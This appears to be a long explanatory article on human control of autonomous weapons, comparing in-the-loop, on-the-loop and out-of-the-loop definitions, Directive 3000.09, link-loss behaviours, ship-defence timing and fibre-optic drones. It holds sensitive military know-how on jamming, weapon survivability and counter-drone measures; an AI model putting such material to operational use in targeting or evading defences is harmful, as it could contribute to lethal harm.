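# Human control of autonomous weapons and its trade-off with survivability

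## What do in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop mean?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once a person has activated it. Selecting a target means deciding which object to attack, and engaging it means applying force to it. Such weapons predate the current wave of artificial intelligence. The US Navy first installed Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that shoots at missiles approaching a ship, in 1980, and by the early 1990s Israel had a drone that could find and attack radars unaided. Cheap cameras, processors and image-recognition software have since made similar abilities possible in small drones.

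Armed forces want such weapons partly because they can keep working when an enemy jams radio signals. Opponents object to letting a machine choose whom or what to attack, and they doubt that anyone would be held accountable for its errors. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

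Much of the argument is about a trade-off between human control and survivability. A person who must approve each attack can prevent a mistake, but the weapon then depends on that person and usually on a data link (the communications channel between a weapon and its operator), which an enemy can attack. A weapon that continues without a person avoids this dependence, but its owners give up the chance to correct a mistake late in the attack.

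The usual terms for degrees of human control come from control engineering. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) finds them as early as 1965, in a report for NASA that sorted control systems by whether they had a human in the loop. Military usage now has three levels. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected or approved. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets itself while a person monitors it and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets after activation, and in practice no one can intervene.

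### The steps of an attack

Suppose a force wants to destroy a truck-mounted radar. A sensor first detects an object. Someone or something then identifies it as a radar truck and not a bus, and selects it as the target. The next step is approval, which means judging that the attack is lawful and wanted, and ordering it to go ahead. The force then strikes the truck and assesses whether the strike worked. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. The table shows the person's usual role at each step.

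| Step | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Machine or person | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Machine may suggest; person judges | Machine; person watches | Machine |
| Select | Person, or machine with a person confirming | Machine; person watches | Machine |
| Approve | Person gives an order | No order needed; person can veto | Only a general approval before launch |
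| Strike | Machine, after the order | Machine, unless the person stops it | Machine |
| Assess | Person, often through the machine's sensors | Machine or person | Machine, or people later by other means |

The levels differ in the human's role in selecting and approving targets. A weapon can have a human in the loop even if software does all the detecting and most of the identifying, as long as a person decides which object to attack.

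People also make decisions before launch at every level of control. A mission planner sets the weapon's targets, route and mission limits (the area, duration, target types and abort conditions). An out-of-the-loop weapon therefore still carries out human decisions, but people make them early and in general terms ("radars in this valley, this afternoon"), and nobody makes a further decision about each individual target.

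### Two sets of definitions

The best-known definitions of the three levels come from *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. *Losing Humanity* defines in-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". On-the-loop weapons do both under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons do both "without any human input or interaction". The report also defines a "fully autonomous weapon" as any out-of-the-loop weapon, or any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision is so limited that the human is effectively absent.

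Two days later the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the January 2023 reissue, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

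Whether a munition is semi-autonomous can depend on what counts as a "specific target group". A particular formation of tanks is one, but a model of tank is not, so a munition sent against "that column" is semi-autonomous and one sent against "any tank of that model in the valley" is autonomous. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a legal commentary by Noah Tan published in Just Security in July 2026, describes a case where the distinction is unclear. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't settle whether drones that then search the area for single tanks are still attacking the group that a person chose.

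The Congressional Research Service matches the two vocabularies by pairing "semi-autonomous" with "in the loop", "human-supervised" with "on the loop", and "autonomous" with "out of the loop". These pairings are inexact in at least three ways.

The Pentagon's use of "autonomous" includes supervised weapons, so it covers both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop systems, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) pointed out. An official who reports that a navy has had autonomous weapons for decades and a campaigner who replies that fully autonomous weapons do not exist yet may be describing the same ships.

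Human Rights Watch classifies a weapon by how much supervision the human can really provide, while the Pentagon goes by how much the designers provided for. If a weapon has a working stop button but its operator is overwhelmed, it is fully autonomous by the Human Rights Watch test but operator-supervised by the Pentagon's, unless one reads the Pentagon's words about unacceptable damage very strictly.

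Defensive guns such as Phalanx fall into different categories depending on the source. Human Rights Watch classed them as "automatic", and its proposed ban would not cover them. It borrowed the distinction from the roboticist Noel Sharkey: an automatic machine runs through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting, like a robot arm painting a car, while an autonomous one works in open and unstructured surroundings. The directive has no "automatic" category, and a gun that picks its own targets while a sailor watches fits its definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The reference-work entry *Warfare* (2026) lists Phalanx among out-of-the-loop systems, because a human's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". It also uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons with a human on the loop, while the Pentagon uses the word for weapons with a human in the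 loop.

Officers responsible for these weapons have also misstated the policy. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who then ran requirements for the Pentagon's counter-drone office, told reporters that policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. Gregory Allen wrote that Pelini was "simply wrong" in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The directive contains no such rule, and the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in Pentagon policy.

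The clearest usage combines the Pentagon's criterion, who selects the target, with the campaigners' criterion, whether the supervisor can really intervene.

### Flying alone and choosing targets alone

Manufacturers and officials often call a weapon autonomous when they mean that it flies itself. The X-47B, an experimental US Navy aircraft of the early 2010s, took off, flew a pre-programmed mission and returned to base in response to an operator's mouse clicks. The operator monitored the flight but did not steer. This had no bearing on who would choose targets, since the prototype carried no weapons, and an armed version could have flown just as independently while a person approved every strike.

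Allen, at CSIS, cites a Pentagon official who said in 2020 that future hypersonic missiles should use autonomy to "optimize flight characteristics". This use of autonomy is irrelevant to the directive, whose threshold concerns only selecting and engaging targets. Allen still worried that a foreign government hearing "autonomous" applied to a very fast missile, perhaps one that could carry a nuclear warhead, might draw a much more alarming conclusion than the official intended.

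A weapon can also strike autonomously without being able to travel. A naval mine, for example, stays in place and strikes with no person deciding at that moment, though the directive doesn't cover mines. Choosing targets without a person doesn't require modern AI either. The Israeli radar-hunting drone does it with ordinary software and a list of signals.

The distinction matters because some of the survivability gained from autonomy comes from navigation alone. A drone is harder to stop if it can hold its course without satellite signals or finish its dive after the radio fails, and it can do both while attacking a target its operator chose.

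### What the operators of real weapons do

The clearest case of a human in the loop is the Predator or Reaper, the remotely piloted aircraft that the United States flew over Afghanistan. The crew may be on the other side of the world. The aircraft supplies pictures and helps identify targets, and a person decides whether to fire.

A homing missile is a less obvious example of a weapon with a human in the loop. The operator picks a target and launches the missile, which then steers itself and often cannot be called back. The Department of Defense still counts such "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. Some of them lock on only after launch, when the seeker, the sensor that guides the final approach, switches on near the target area. The operator must rely on tactics and procedure to make it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen target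 in the space it searches. If a fishing boat has drifted into that space, the missile may hit the boat, which no human chose, even though the weapon formally has a human in the loop.

Phalanx can perform every step in the table, from searching for targets to assessing the kill. The crew's role depends on the mode. In a manual mode, a sailor gives the order to fire at a track the system has picked out, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode, the gun fires at whatever meets its criteria, but the sailor can make it hold fire, so the human is on the loop if there is time to intervene. Aegis, the combat system that directs air-defence missiles on American destroyers and cruisers, has modes ranging from one in which the crew orders each launch to one in which the system launches at any track that meets conditions the crew set in advance. In the latter mode, the crew watches and can break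 off the engagement.

In similar land-based systems, the operator's role can be very small. The Army's Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system, or C-RAM, is a version of the Phalanx that defends bases, and an Army publication describes an operator who certifies each target. The military writer Peter Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, says the operator has half a second to override the machine. Israel's Iron Dome formally has a human in the loop, since the operator must accept or refuse the system's recommended response to an incoming rocket, but the operator has to decide almost at once.

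Harpy, the radar-hunting drone, is at the out-of-the-loop end of the range. In autonomous mode it circles over an area for up to nine hours and compares the radio emissions it picks up with a stored library of enemy radars. When one matches, the drone homes in on the source and destroys it. People choose the area, the time and the contents of the library, but the drone selects the particular radar to attack. In 2012 Human Rights Watch listed Harpy among "precursors", systems in which humans kept control over the decision to use lethal force, which is hard to reconcile with how it works. Allen reports that the manufacturer openly acknowledges that Harpy is an autonomous weapon, which is correct as far as target selection is concerned.

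### One munition, three settings

The modes of Phalanx suggest that the level of human control depends on how a machine is used. In a hypothetical case, a brigade wants to attack rocket launchers with a small munition that can circle for forty minutes. The munition has a camera, image-recognition software, a data link and a warhead.

On the approval setting, the human is in the loop because the munition attacks only on an operator's order. It sends back pictures and marks each vehicle that its software classes as a launcher. The operator studies one, concludes that it is a launcher and not a timber lorry, and orders the attack. If no order comes, the munition comes down in an empty field when its battery runs low.

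The veto setting puts the human on the loop. The munition marks a launcher, starts a twenty-second countdown on the operator's screen, and attacks when the countdown ends unless the operator cancels.

On the silent setting, the planner draws a box on the map, and the munition attacks the first object inside it that the software classifies as a launcher. Nobody is watching or able to intervene, so the human is out of the loop, even though the airframe, camera, software and warhead are unchanged.

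If the data link fails on the approval setting after the order has gone through, the munition can still finish its attack on the vehicle the operator chose, and the human remains in the loop. On the veto setting, how much control the human keeps depends on what the planner, hours earlier, instructed the munition to do if it lost the signal. If it aborts, the human was really supervising it. If it continues, the human is out of the loop from that moment, whatever the mission order calls the weapon.

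Real weapons, too, can fall into different categories depending on how people use them. The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and they can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. Yet in a 2023 interview, which Tan cites in Just Security, the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage, so a drone that could be autonomous is semi-autonomous by policy. The Turkish Kargu-2 may be an opposite case. Its maker, STM, says that a human operator fully performs its precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters with no data connection between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there, which STM disputes. Inspecting the drone could not settle the matter, because the answer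 depends on how its users set it that day.

When the Department of Defense decides which approvals a weapon needs, it treats one with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. This is a sensible precaution because switching a weapon's mode is much easier than redesigning it.

### Survivability and predictability

A weapon's survivability is the chance that it avoids or withstands enemy action long enough to do its task. A bomber's task includes returning home. A loitering munition destroys itself when it succeeds, so it only needs to survive until it reaches the target. Enemy action includes gunfire, missiles, jamming, false signals and anything else that stops the mission, even without physically damaging the weapon. A weapon's survivability can also differ from that of the force it protects. A ship's captain may willingly lose a decoy or a drone if the ship survives, and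 Phalanx exists to protect the ship that carries it.

The levels of control affect survivability because they differ in how long a weapon needs a communications link to its operator. With a human in the loop, who must approve the attack, the weapon needs a link until the order arrives, and a missile whose operator picks the target before launch may need none at all. With a human on the loop, who can veto the attack, it needs a link for as long as someone might have to stop it. With the human out of the loop, it can operate without one. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a policy paper of July 2026, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call the link to an operator the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. How much a given weapon gains by operating without a link varies with the enemy and has to be judged from evidence.

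Predictability is how well a particular person can foresee what the weapon will do. The operator wants as much of it as possible, and the Pentagon requires it by saying that weapons must "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon should also be as hard as possible for that enemy to predict.

A mission that is more predictable to its planner can also be more predictable to the enemy. A scripted mission is easy for the planner to foresee because its route, targets, timing and responses are fixed before launch. The enemy can foresee it too if they learn the script or work it out from the last five missions. But a mission the planner can predict isn't always one the enemy can predict, because the planner knows things the enemy has to find out. For example, Harpy's operators know which radars are in its library, while its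 opponents may have to guess.

### What the loop leaves out

Critics of the loop vocabulary complain that it describes where a person sits in the process but not what that person knows or can do. DiNapoli takes an example from the campaign group Article 36, in which someone presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information. That person is as much in the loop as a trained officer who has studied the target for an hour. The term sets no minimum standard of understanding, time or authority, so an official can truthfully promise a human in the loop while committing to very little.

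Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, make a similar complaint about AI decision systems in general. They argue that the phrase "in the loop" conflates two meanings. When a colleague keeps you in the loop, you receive information, and nobody expects you to act. In an engineer's control loop, sensors supply readings and instructions go back to the machinery. A supervisor with a live video feed and no working abort command is in the loop only in the first sense. The paper also cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which combinations of humans and AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Those studies did not concern weapons, but they are evidence against assuming that adding a person must improve a decision.

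DiNapoli adds that the answer depends on which process counts as the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The US Air Force is developing drones that will fly beside crewed fighters, and its secretary at the time compared the pilot to someone calling plays in American football. Whether that pilot is in the loop also depends on the definition. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, has described a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. The former judge James Baker has argued that a human is always in the loop, because a human writes the code and chooses to deploy the machine, which would mean that every weapon has a human in the loop.

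Focusing on the operator can also draw attention away from the designers. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew. Safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. This was a navigation accident and is only an analogy for weapons, but a confusing screen can also lead someone supervising a weapon to make errors.

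The difference between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is generally "one of degree, rather than kind", according to *Warfare*. The entry describes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within an area, and classes it as out of the loop even though a commander can switch it off. Human Rights Watch had conceded much the same when it counted barely supervised weapons as fully autonomous. In 2012 it discussed tests in which one operator with a laptop commanded a swarm of drones, and it reported that many experts thought effective oversight of dozens or hundreds of aircraft implausible.

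Whether a human is on the loop or out of it is a matter of degree, but the distinction is still useful because parts of it can be measured. These include the time between the warning and the strike, the time a trained person needs to notice, judge and act, the number of weapons that person is watching, and how often the stop command gets through. If the available time is shorter than the time needed, the human is out of the loop, even if they have a switch to stop the weapon.

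The complaint about knowledge and power is the more serious of the two, because defining a person's position relative to the loop more precisely would not resolve it. DiNapoli would drop the loop and ask for "meaningful human control", a disputed standard for how much understanding, judgment and power to intervene people must keep. Tan thinks that phrase is just as ambiguous. The three levels are a quick way to sort weapons by who selects the target, but they can't replace a description of what the operator sees, how much time the operator has and what the operator can change.

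### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

All these definitions start from a weapon, such as a gun, missile or drone. Bondar and Mande of CSIS argue that they no longer should. Modern forces run software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. Bondar and Mande think this software can select and engage targets exactly as the directive defines it, and will soon do so without an operator in the loop. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent with that ability, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one".

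The logical case for this is strong. The Pentagon's test concerns what a system does, regardless of what it is made of. If a command program picks the target and a simple drone flies to the coordinates, an inspector who examines only the drone will miss the software that selected the target. The June 2026 memorandum also requires that people be able to monitor and correct AI systems. Bondar and Mande object that a definition covering only the munition leaves the most important layer outside the safeguards.

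However, the directive's existing wording may already cover more than they acknowledge. A weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator selected its targets. If a program selects them instead of a person, the program and the drone together fit the definition of an autonomous weapon system, at least on a literal reading. The gap would then be limited to software that is added separately, after the drone has been approved, and changes where the targets come from. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and a developer could try to claim that exclusion for a command program. Adding a sentence to rule this out might be enough.

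The other difficulty is how much the wider definition covers. Bondar and Mande would include any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Read broadly, that includes programs that rank intelligence reports or suggest flight paths, many of which only advise a commander who then decides. Their formal definition is narrower, since a program that recommends a target for a person to approve has not engaged anything. But recommending a target is hard to distinguish from selecting one, as with C-RAM. A commander who accepts eighty recommendations an hour may be choosing targets or may be approving whatever the program recommends, and widening the definition of "weapon" does not help determine which.

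Tan, who favours an update over an overhaul, partly agrees with them. In the Just Security article, Tan accepts that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected platforms than in any one weapon, and asks the Pentagon to state where AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step actions fall in its categories. The remaining dispute is whether that calls for a new definition of a weapon or for clearer instructions on applying the old one.

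## How does relying on a human operator affect whether a weapon survives?

Anyone who approves or supervises a weapon's attacks must receive information from it, make a decision and send back an answer in time, and an enemy can interfere at every stage. The Defense Science Board (2016), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, listed intermittent communications, rapid decisions and dangerous missions among the problems that autonomy could ease. The board wanted the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster, though it admitted that autonomy's value was difficult to quantify.

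### The costs of depending on an operator

The data link is the most obvious weak point. An enemy can jam it by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, so that the weapon cannot pick out its operator's signal. Terrain, distance and the curve of the Earth can also break the link, according to Bondar and Mande of CSIS, who write that most of today's unmanned systems crash or drift off course once that happens. Losing the link mainly threatens the weapon, though soldiers who were counting on the strike may suffer too. A drone that a pilot steers by hand immediately becomes uncontrollable, while one that flies itself can keep going until it needs a person's approval.

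Transmitting also gives away positions. An operator who has to judge a target needs pictures from the weapon, and over a radio link the operator's commands are transmissions too. An enemy with suitable receivers may detect either signal and estimate where it comes from. The weapon's signal warns the defenders that it is coming, and the operator's signal can draw fire onto the crew. *Fiber Optic Drones* (Braszko, 2025), an article for the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, notes that many anti-drone systems rely on radio emissions to find drones and so struggle with those that emit almost none.

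Danger to crews matters because remote control is meant to keep people out of harm's way. When the United States lost an F-15E over Iran in April 2026, the effort to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to CSIS. A downed drone has no crew to rescue, but operators working a few kilometres behind the front are less protected if their radio reveals their position. When a Reaper's crew is on another continent, only the aircraft is in danger.

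Approval also takes time. A drone that circles while its operator studies a picture stays within range of enemy guns for longer, and the target may drive away. With a defensive weapon, the delay gives an incoming missile more time to reach whatever the weapon protects.

Operators are also scarce. Bondar and Mande count three to six people for a single first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its onboard camera. Besides the pilot, a typical mission has someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike. A unit with ten pilots can have at most ten drones attacking at once, however many it has in stock. This limit makes the drones easier to stop, because defenders can only handle so many at a time. A gun crew that can stop five drones a minute may cope with thirty that arrive over ten minutes,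 but not with thirty that arrive together.

A shortage of pilots makes each attacking weapon easier to shoot down and puts more people near the front for every drone in the air. It can also leave a base with too few interceptors in flight when a large raid arrives. Training more pilots would not entirely solve this, because Braszko points out that radio-controlled drones in the same area begin to interfere with one another's signals. Having one person supervise many weapons would help only if that person could still follow what each was doing.

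### A time budget for defending a ship

Delay matters most when a ship has to defend itself. The US military began automating its air defences after the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington research institute. SAGE, a network that guarded the continental United States from the late 1950s, combined reports from many radars into tracks and showed its operators which defences were within range, and the operators then ordered the engagement. Operators had time to do this when bombers had to cross an ocean, but they may not when a missile is flying towards a ship just above the sea.

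Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 km away. The ship's systems need 20 seconds to confirm that the object is real and work out its course. Once launched, an interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach the missile. A person has the rest of the missile's flight time to decide whether to launch the interceptor.

| | Slower missile | Faster missile |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 300 m/s | 900 m/s |
| Time from detection to impact | 83 seconds | 28 seconds |
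| Tracking | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Interceptor's flight | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Time left for a person | 48 seconds | None (7 seconds short) |

Real missiles fly at comparable speeds. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, gives a speed of about 1,100 km/h (306 m/s) for a cruise missile belonging to Yemen's Houthi movement. According to *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a US Navy training text, the faster class of anti-ship missile flies at twice the speed of sound or more, and the time from detection to engagement is less than a minute.

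Even 48 seconds is an overestimate, because the calculation assumes the interceptor meets the missile at the ship's side. A crew that wants to destroy the missile at least 3 km away, so that the debris falls short, loses 10 seconds. If they also want to see whether the first interceptor has missed before firing a second, they lose another 15 and have 23 left. An attacker can reduce the time further by sending several missiles. If four arrive together, an officer who judges them one at a time has 12 of the original 48 seconds for each. Ousborne, in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, a 1993 engineering paper from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, reported that European manufacturers were already describing ways to make their missiles arrive almost simultaneously.

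A quicker or better-trained officer would make no difference against the faster missile, because the ship's response would be 7 seconds too late even if the officer decided instantly. Earlier detection would help, but to give a person 10 seconds to decide, the ship would have to detect the missile at about 40 km. Because of the Earth's curve, a radar 30 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 4 metres only within about 31 km, so the ship would need a warning from an aircraft or another vessel.

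Faster tracking is the other remedy. If the ship needed 5 seconds to establish a track instead of 20, the officer would have 8 seconds even against the faster missile. Ousborne described radar upgrades that would cut the time needed to form a track from several seconds to less than one. Automating the early steps of an attack can therefore leave time for a human decision at the end.

Eight seconds is still very little, and Ousborne recommended that operators manage the system through rules set beforehand instead of reacting to each threat as it appears. The crew would decide what kind of track justifies firing, perhaps anything fast and low that heads for the ship from a certain direction. Ousborne's laboratory was helping the Navy plan these upgrades, so it was not a neutral judge of whether the Navy needed them, but that does not affect the arithmetic. Ousborne also acknowledged a difficulty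 with such rules, which is that the system has to tell attackers apart from the many airliners and merchant ships in coastal waters.

Military Times (2024) reported that in January 2024 a Houthi missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. At the speed Tollast gives, the missile was about six seconds from impact. The defence official who confirmed the incident would not explain why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped it earlier. The incident shows how little time the last layer of defence has, but not that slow human approval let the missile get so close.

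The strongest case for letting a weapon fire without individual approval is defending against attacks that are urgent or overwhelming in number, and even some critics of autonomous weapons accept part of it. Directive 3000.09 exempts certain supervised systems from the Pentagon's special senior review if they defend crewed ships or occupied bases, among other permitted uses, against such attacks and select only objects, not people, as targets. Human Rights Watch (2023) found the directive inadequate overall but conceded that such an exception "may be legitimate". Cowen and Williams (2021) reach a similar position from the military side in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre. They prefer systems that wait for a person's consent, except when there is almost no time available.

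The case does not apply as easily to attack. A drone sent against a parked rocket launcher usually has minutes to strike, rather than a few seconds, which leaves time for human approval. If the operator hesitates too long, the force loses an opportunity and perhaps a drone, and the launcher may go on to kill someone. But because there is time for approval, the argument for removing the operator has to rest on the communications link, the exposure of the crew or the number of weapons.

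### Right strikes and wrong strikes

An example with invented figures illustrates the trade-off for attacking weapons. A force launches 100 munitions at enemy rocket launchers. If an operator must approve each strike, jamming leaves only 40 with a working link, and 95% of those strike the right target. Without an operator, 90 arrive, and 80% of those select the right target.

| Out of 100 weapons | With an operator | Without an operator |
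|---|---|---|
| Able to attack | 40 | 90 |
| Right strikes | 38 | 72 |
| Wrong strikes | 2 | 18 |
| No strike | 60 | 10 |

Removing the operator nearly doubles the number of right strikes, to 72, but raises the number of wrong strikes ninefold, to 18. Wrong strikes rise so steeply because 2.25 times as many weapons attack and each attack is four times as likely to go wrong. Reporting either total alone, 72 or 18, would be accurate but would leave out part of the trade-off.

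The force could instead keep the operators and launch more weapons. About 190 munitions with operators would produce the same 72 right strikes and about 4 wrong ones. Avoiding 14 wrong strikes would take 90 extra munitions and the crews to fly them. A government could reasonably do this if it had cheap drones and plenty of pilots, but might be unable to if the weapons were expensive missiles or every pilot was already busy.

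If a better link kept 76 of the 100 weapons connected, the operators would achieve as many right strikes as the autonomous weapons, with 4 wrong strikes instead of 18. The case for removing the operator therefore weakens as the enemy's jamming becomes less effective.

The model treats all wrong strikes as equal, although hitting a burnt-out lorry wastes a munition, while hitting an ambulance kills the people inside. It also leaves out where the attack takes place, even though software that is right 80% of the time may be tolerable in an empty desert but indefensible in a town. Finally, it doesn't include the possibility that an operator looks at the scene and decides to strike nothing, which may be the most valuable thing an operator does.

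The table leaves out the victims of launchers that go on firing because 60 weapons never strike, and any operators whom the enemy finds and kills. Both omissions favour keeping the operator. The model also treats errors as independent of one another, which favours removing the operator. A hundred munitions running the same software may all make the same mistake on the same afternoon if the enemy finds a disguise that works or if the local buses resemble launchers. An average of 18 wrong strikes could come from many days with 5 and a few with 60.

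The percentages would also change during a war, since an enemy facing autonomous weapons would spend less on jammers and more on decoys. Arithmetic can't determine how many wrong strikes are acceptable, and the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 doesn't give a number either. Its 2023 version defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this doesn't mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

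### What should a weapon do when the link fails?

The example compares a weapon that always needs its operator with one that never does, but many designs fall in between. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017), Hall, a retired US Air Force colonel who analysed autonomy for the Joint Staff, observes that a system's degree of autonomy can vary as it moves in and out of contact with its operators. A planner can choose among five main instructions for the weapon to follow when contact ends.

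| Instruction if the link fails | Control that people keep | Effect on survival and the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | No attack happens without a person | The force may recover the weapon, but it has to cross the enemy's defences again and the mission fails |
| Wait for the link to return | No attack happens while the operator is cut off | The weapon uses up fuel or battery and stays exposed |
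| Abort by landing, disarming or crashing somewhere safe | No attack happens | The force usually loses the weapon, and the enemy has defeated it by jamming alone |
| Continue against the approved target | A person chose the target but can no longer cancel | Jamming after approval does not stop the attack |
| Choose a new target | Only the mission limits set before launch | Jamming the link has the least effect |

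If a weapon loses its link to the operator, returning to base makes sense for an expensive aircraft that can fly home, but not for a small munition without the range to get back. Waiting helps when a hill blocks the link for thirty seconds, but does little against a jammer that will run all day. A planner can combine the two, for example by programming the weapon to wait two minutes and then return.

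All three cautious instructions reward jamming, because an enemy who learns that the weapon abandons its attack when it loses contact has a strong reason to build more jammers. Instructing the weapon to choose a new target removes that reward, but human control then ends whenever and wherever the jamming works, possibly above a village. The commander has therefore agreed in advance to an autonomous attack without knowing when it will begin.

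Letting a munition continue against an approved target after it loses its link is often the best trade-off, because the most intense jamming may come after approval, close to the target. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 70 of the 100 munitions keep their links until approval but only 40 keep them until impact. If all 70 could finish the attack by themselves as accurately as before, they would make about 66 right strikes and 4 wrong ones. The force would get most of the benefit of removing the operator, while a person would still choose every target.

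However, this assumes that the munition stays locked on to the chosen vehicle and doesn't switch to a similar one beside it. It also assumes that nothing important changes between approval and impact. Very little may change in ten seconds, but in ten minutes the crew may have surrendered or a school bus may have pulled up alongside. The longer the gap, the less "continue against the approved target" reflects what the operator approved. A planner can limit the danger by making approvals expire.

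The 2023 directive requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a time and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. A weapon that has lost its link cannot get that input, so it must stop once it goes outside those limits. This particular rule allows it to continue within them, so the choice of limits matters as much as the instruction about the link.

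A weapon's link to its operator often weakens before it fails, and a good design would use that as a warning. Cowen and Williams describe automation whose difficulties stay hidden until it suddenly breaks down. In their example, an unmanned boat holds its position by running its engine harder and harder because seaweed has fouled the propeller. They want the boat to alert its supervisor that it is compensating, while there is still time to act. A weapon could alert its operator to a fading link in the same way. An operator who gets twenty seconds' notice can approve the target, cancel the attack or recall the weapon, instead of leaving it to follow a default chosen in advance.

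### Control through a cable

Fibre-optic drones let an operator stay in the loop despite jamming. The drone carries a spool of thin glass fibre that unwinds behind it as it flies. The fibre carries video to the operator and commands to the drone, so there is no radio signal to jam. The drone is also hard to detect by its emissions. It can enter tunnels and bunkers, where a radio link would fail, and several can work close together without interfering with one another's signals.

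Ukrainian and Russian forces have both adopted drones controlled through fibre-optic cable. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that these models made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used in September 2026, compared with about a fifth earlier. In November an adviser to Ukraine's president reported that Russia had increased its use of cable-controlled Molniya drones, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026). These figures do not measure how often the drones hit their targets, but armies under pressure have accepted the inconvenience of a cable and kept a pilot in control.

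The cable linking a fibre-optic drone to its operator limits the drone's range and payload. A Ukrainian operator told Euromaidan Press (2025) that the drones typically reached 10 to 20 km and that some units had managed 32 km. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentions cables of up to 50 km in some cases. A longer cable means a heavier spool, which leaves less weight for the warhead. The drones are also slower and harder to fly than ordinary ones, and Braszko says that their pilots need special training.

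Accounts differ on how easily the cable snags. Braszko found it surprisingly robust and reports that fast drones can trail it through forests without tangling. The Ukrainian operator said the longest flights had to be low and straight to keep the cable from sagging or catching. These accounts can both be true, since Braszko also warns that the drone becomes harder to control as the cable lengthens, and that circling an object can break the cable. But a weapon that has to fly straight has fewer possible routes, and an enemy may be able to exploit that.

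The cable reduces the crew's exposure but does not eliminate it. Fibres glint in the light, especially when covered in frost, and several fibres starting from the same place can show an observer where the crew is working. Braszko adds that a little radio energy may leak from the equipment near the operator, though it is very hard to detect.

Opponents have also begun to attack the cable. In October 2026, Chapple's *'Smart Barbed Wire'* reported that Ukraine was using a fence-like device to snag and cut the fibres of incoming drones. Supply is another weakness. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage* says data centres have bought so much fibre that a Ukrainian defence firm reported a tenfold rise in price.

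Fibre therefore deals well with jamming and fairly well with exposure, but the operator still needs time to look and decide, and each drone still needs its own pilot. It is also useless for a missile that must travel 500 km. Within its range, though, fibre weakens the claim that jamming leaves an army no choice except autonomy. In the invented example, weapons guided by cable would make as many correct strikes as the autonomous version if 76 of 100 reached their targets under operator control. Whether real cables do as well depends on the terrain, the distance and the enemy.

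### How an operator can help a weapon survive

Operators burden the weapon in the ways described so far, but they also choose targets more accurately. A person who recognises an inflatable tank saves the munition for a real one, since a munition that dives on a decoy has failed as completely as one that a gun has shot down.

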